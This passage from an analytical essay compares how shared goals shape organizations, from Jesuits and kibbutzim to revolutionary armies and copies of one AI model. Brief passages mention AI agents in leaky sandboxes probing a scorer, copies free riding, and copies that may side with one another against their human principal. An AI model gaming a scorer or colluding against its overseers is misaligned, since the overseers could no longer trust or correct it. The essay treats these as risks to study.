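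Paying mismatched workers per letter raised their output by 4.8 letters, nearly as much as the 4.9 gained by matching workers to their candidate under flat pay. The same bonus was poor value for matched workers. The averages in the table imply that an employer paying 50 cents a letter would spend about $1.08 for each extra letter from a mismatched worker and $4.32 for each extra one from a matched worker, because it also pays for letters they would have written anyway. In the journal version, Carpenter and Gong (2016) likewise concluded that performance pay worked mostly on mismatched workers.

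Among matched workers, those who gave more money to their candidate did not produce more letters. Extra fervour may add little once someone is willing to work, but the result could also reflect the limit on how many letters anyone can address in 15 minutes. Addressing letters is also far simpler than running a mission or a guerrilla cell.

People may care about their leader's motives as well as the cause. *What drives motivated agents* (Koppel and Regner, 2019) reports an experiment in which workers cared mostly about whether the principal shared their mission. A member may therefore lose enthusiasm when he stops trusting his leader's commitment, even if his own work still serves the cause.

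### What people gain and lose by agreeing

In *Culture Clash* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen modelled a firm's culture as shared beliefs and values. His model predicts that people who agree will delegate more, monitor less, put more effort into carrying out decisions, coordinate faster and communicate more. They will also spend less time lobbying one another and be more satisfied, but they will experiment less and collect less information.

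A small example shows how agreement can have both effects. A manager must choose between two methods, and the right one will earn £100. She is 80% sure it is method A. If her worker agrees, she can leave the choice to him and expect £80. If he is 80% sure of method B, she expects only £20 from leaving it to him, so controlling his choice is worth £60 to her. If she insists on A, a worker who agrees expects £80 and has a reason to work hard, while one who disagrees expects £20 and may see little point in doing so.

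If a test could reveal the right method in advance, the worker who agrees would think it raised the expected payoff from £80 to £100, so it would be worth £20 to him. The worker who disagrees would think it raised the payoff from £20 to £100, so it would be worth £80 to him. If the test costs £50, only the worker who disagrees will want it. All of this would be the same if method A were wrong, so a firm can be confident and work hard while using the wrong method.

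The prediction about communication fits the Jesuits' letters and the AI agents' message board. The prediction about monitoring fits the Jesuits less well, though distance may explain why they wrote so many reports. The AI agents also don't neatly fit the prediction about information. They searched hard for facts about the scorer, but in most of their searching they assumed there was a check that did not exist.

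A leader who sees everyone enforcing the same rule can't conclude that everyone believes in it. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analysed why people may enforce norms that contradict their own beliefs. An organization's norms can then drift away from what its members think. A Chinese official who demanded impossible harvests in 1958, or a guerrilla who denounced a friend, may have been enforcing a norm that contradicted their own beliefs.

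### The cases side by side

| Case | Source of sameness | Monitoring kept | Comparison available | What shared goals saved | How the group split or erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesuits | Selection and long formation | Overlapping reports, accounts of conscience | Franciscan missions, Jesuits in Mexico | Perhaps some supervision of distant missionaries | Disputed rule from Rome and the Chinese rites |
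| Religious communes | Faith and strict rules | Daily contact | Secular communes | Fewer early collapses, partly for other reasons | Over a third still failed within ten years |
| Kibbutzim | Ideals, trial periods | Neighbours | City residents, richer and poorer kibbutzim | Some restraint in using common funds | High earners left |
| Hutterites | Upbringing | Daily contact, gossip | None close | Wages | Colonies divide as they grow |
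| Bolsheviks to 1921 | Doctrine and shared danger | Little that worked | Rival socialist parties | Perhaps faster joint action | Divided over the rising and the peace |
| Blanqui's and Guevara's bands | Commitment | Small numbers, secrecy | Bolsheviks, Castro's rebels | Joint action by a few | Too few people joined |
| Revolutionary regimes | Doctrine, war, fear | Party control, police | Other autocracies | Possibly some splits among leaders | Purges, famines |
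| Chinese officials, 1958–61 | Party doctrine, ambition | Reports up one hierarchy | Counties with different targets | No clear saving | False harvest figures |
| Japanese and Philippine purges | Commitment, doctrine | Self-criticism, interrogation | None close | No clear saving | Killed their own members |
| German army | Schooling, propaganda, regional units | Courts and executions | Areas with better and worse radio reception | Some effort beyond orders | Kept fighting a lost war |
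| Union army companies | Shared origins, belief | Few arrests, opinion at home | More and less similar companies | Fewer desertions | Some men still deserted |
| Elite units | Hard courses, shared experience | Light in the field | Other elite divisions | Perhaps close supervision | Hid killings, joined a putsch |
| Al-Qaeda and its Iraqi branch | Doctrine, low pay | Receipts and reports | Local wages | High pay for danger | Quarrelled over money, then split |
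| AI copies in games | Identical weights | Usually none | Other models | Depended on model and prompt | Free riding, identical mistakes |
| AI agents, July 2026 | Similar weights, training and tasks | Sandboxes that leaked | None that isolates shared goals | Perhaps the cost of preventing free riding | A false belief about the scorer |

Most of these groups still monitored their members substantially, and several of those that monitored less were badly deceived or hid serious misconduct. Costa and Kahn's study of the Union army provides some of the best evidence that unity can reduce the need for monitoring, because most men stayed although the army had little power to make them. Even there, similarity among the soldiers seems to have mattered more than ideology.

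### Why the groups split

The splits can be sorted by what would have ended each dispute. Better evidence might have settled disagreements over means, such as the Bolsheviks' quarrel over peace with Germany or the Jesuits' quarrel with other missionaries over Chinese ceremonies. Disputes over authority, such as Guevara's with the Bolivian communists and Baghdadi's with Zawahiri, needed agreement on who was in charge. Lenin's party faced a similar problem after his death, when its leaders fought over the succession.

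More money or posts would have eased conflicts over resources. The West German group's split over how to spend its stolen money was partly a conflict of this kind, as was the departure of kibbutz members for higher earnings. Dividing a Hutterite colony eases such conflicts.

Loyalty to a subgroup is the likely cause of a member's behavior when he would have behaved differently towards strangers. A Canadian paratrooper who would have reported a crime by soldiers from another regiment might have kept quiet about one by his friends. National attachments among the Spanish Jesuits had a similar effect on a larger scale.

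Several splits, including the one between China and the Soviet Union, had more than one cause. Some conflicts fit none of the four categories because the two sides no longer wanted the same outcome. In Algiers, for example, Saint Marc kept fighting for a goal his government had abandoned.

Disputes over means usually did less lasting damage when both sides accepted someone's right to decide. Papal rulings helped keep the Jesuits together, and the Left Communists stayed in their party after losing the vote on peace. But the American Trotskyists split over means in 1940 even though they had a voting rule. A ruling is less useful in a dispute over authority, because the losers may deny that anyone had the right to make it.

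### Selection, formation and survival

Most of these organizations both selected and trained their members, so it is hard to say which did more. Carpenter and Gong's experiment trained nobody in politics and still found a large gap, which shows how much selection alone could achieve. Most of the Bolsheviks of October 1917 had joined that year, so they had not had long training either. In the Vietnam War, American special units got worse when they lowered their entry standards.

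Formation can also change people. German soldiers from areas with better reception of Nazi radio won more medals, and kibbutz members became more supportive of unequal pay after their kibbutz introduced it. On this evidence, selection is the better-supported explanation for willingness to work. Formation may matter more when members must make similar decisions far from their leaders, as Jesuit missionaries did, but no comparison has tested this well.

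The procurement officers' character and training changed little between administrations, yet their results changed with the president's party. An organization can choose and train people well and still lose their agreement when its leaders change course.

Survivorship bias weakens claims about performance more in some cases than in others. It matters little for the procurement officers or Union soldiers, because researchers followed both those who did well and those who did badly. It also matters less for nineteenth-century communes, because historians also counted the ones that collapsed. The Jesuits and the revolutionary regimes are harder to judge because they became famous by succeeding.

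Counting the revolutionary movements that never took power could change the comparison considerably. About 64% of revolutionary regimes lasted 30 years when Finland and Hungary are included, compared with 19% of other autocracies. If one equally fervent movement failed to take power for each one that succeeded, only 32% of all the movements would have produced a regime that lasted 30 years. With two and a half failures for every success, the share would be about 18%. A fair comparison would also have to count failed attempts to found other autocracies, which would lower the 19%.

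This bias affects evidence of splits and errors less, because surviving groups probably had fewer serious failures than groups that disappeared. But investigators mostly study groups in which something has gone wrong, so the cases can show that unified groups make these mistakes, though not how often.

### What copying would change

Copying an AI model would affect each source of conflict or error differently:

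| Source of trouble | Likely effect of copying | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different characters at the start | Removes it | All copies begin with the same dispositions |
| Loss of a leader | Mostly removes it | A new copy can take over, though it needs the old one's notes |
| Disagreement over means | Leaves some | Copies judge alike but may see different evidence |
| Rivalry for authority | Leaves it | Two copies that each want control want different outcomes |
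| Competition for resources | Leaves it | With separate scores, one copy's gain can be another's loss |
| Dispersed knowledge | Leaves it | A copy does not automatically know what another has learned |
| Impostors | Could worsen it | If all members write alike, style doesn't reveal who sent a message |
| Loyalty to a subgroup | Could worsen it | Copies may side with one another against their human principal |
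| Shared mistakes | Could worsen it | A copy checking another's work may have the same misconception |

Copying also concentrates the risk of a bad match. Suppose each worker, or each model, has a 10% chance of opposing its employer's mission and otherwise supports it. A firm that hires 1,000 people independently will get about 100 opponents and almost never more than 130. A firm that runs 1,000 copies of one model has a 90% chance of getting no opponents and a 10% chance of getting 1,000. If Carpenter and Gong's effects applied to both firms, the expected output of each would be about 20% higher than with indifferent workers, but the second firm would have a 10% chance of producing 43% less than with indifferent workers.

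The loss could be worse with AI agents, because agents with the wrong goal might work hard at something harmful, while a mismatched student usually just completed fewer letters. Reliably testing one copy before making the others would reduce the risk.

A developer may also be able to correct a mismatch faster than a government can. New presidents had to work with mostly the same procurement officers, whereas a developer can sometimes redirect every copy by changing a prompt. But an outsider who gains control of the copies' shared instructions could also redirect them all.
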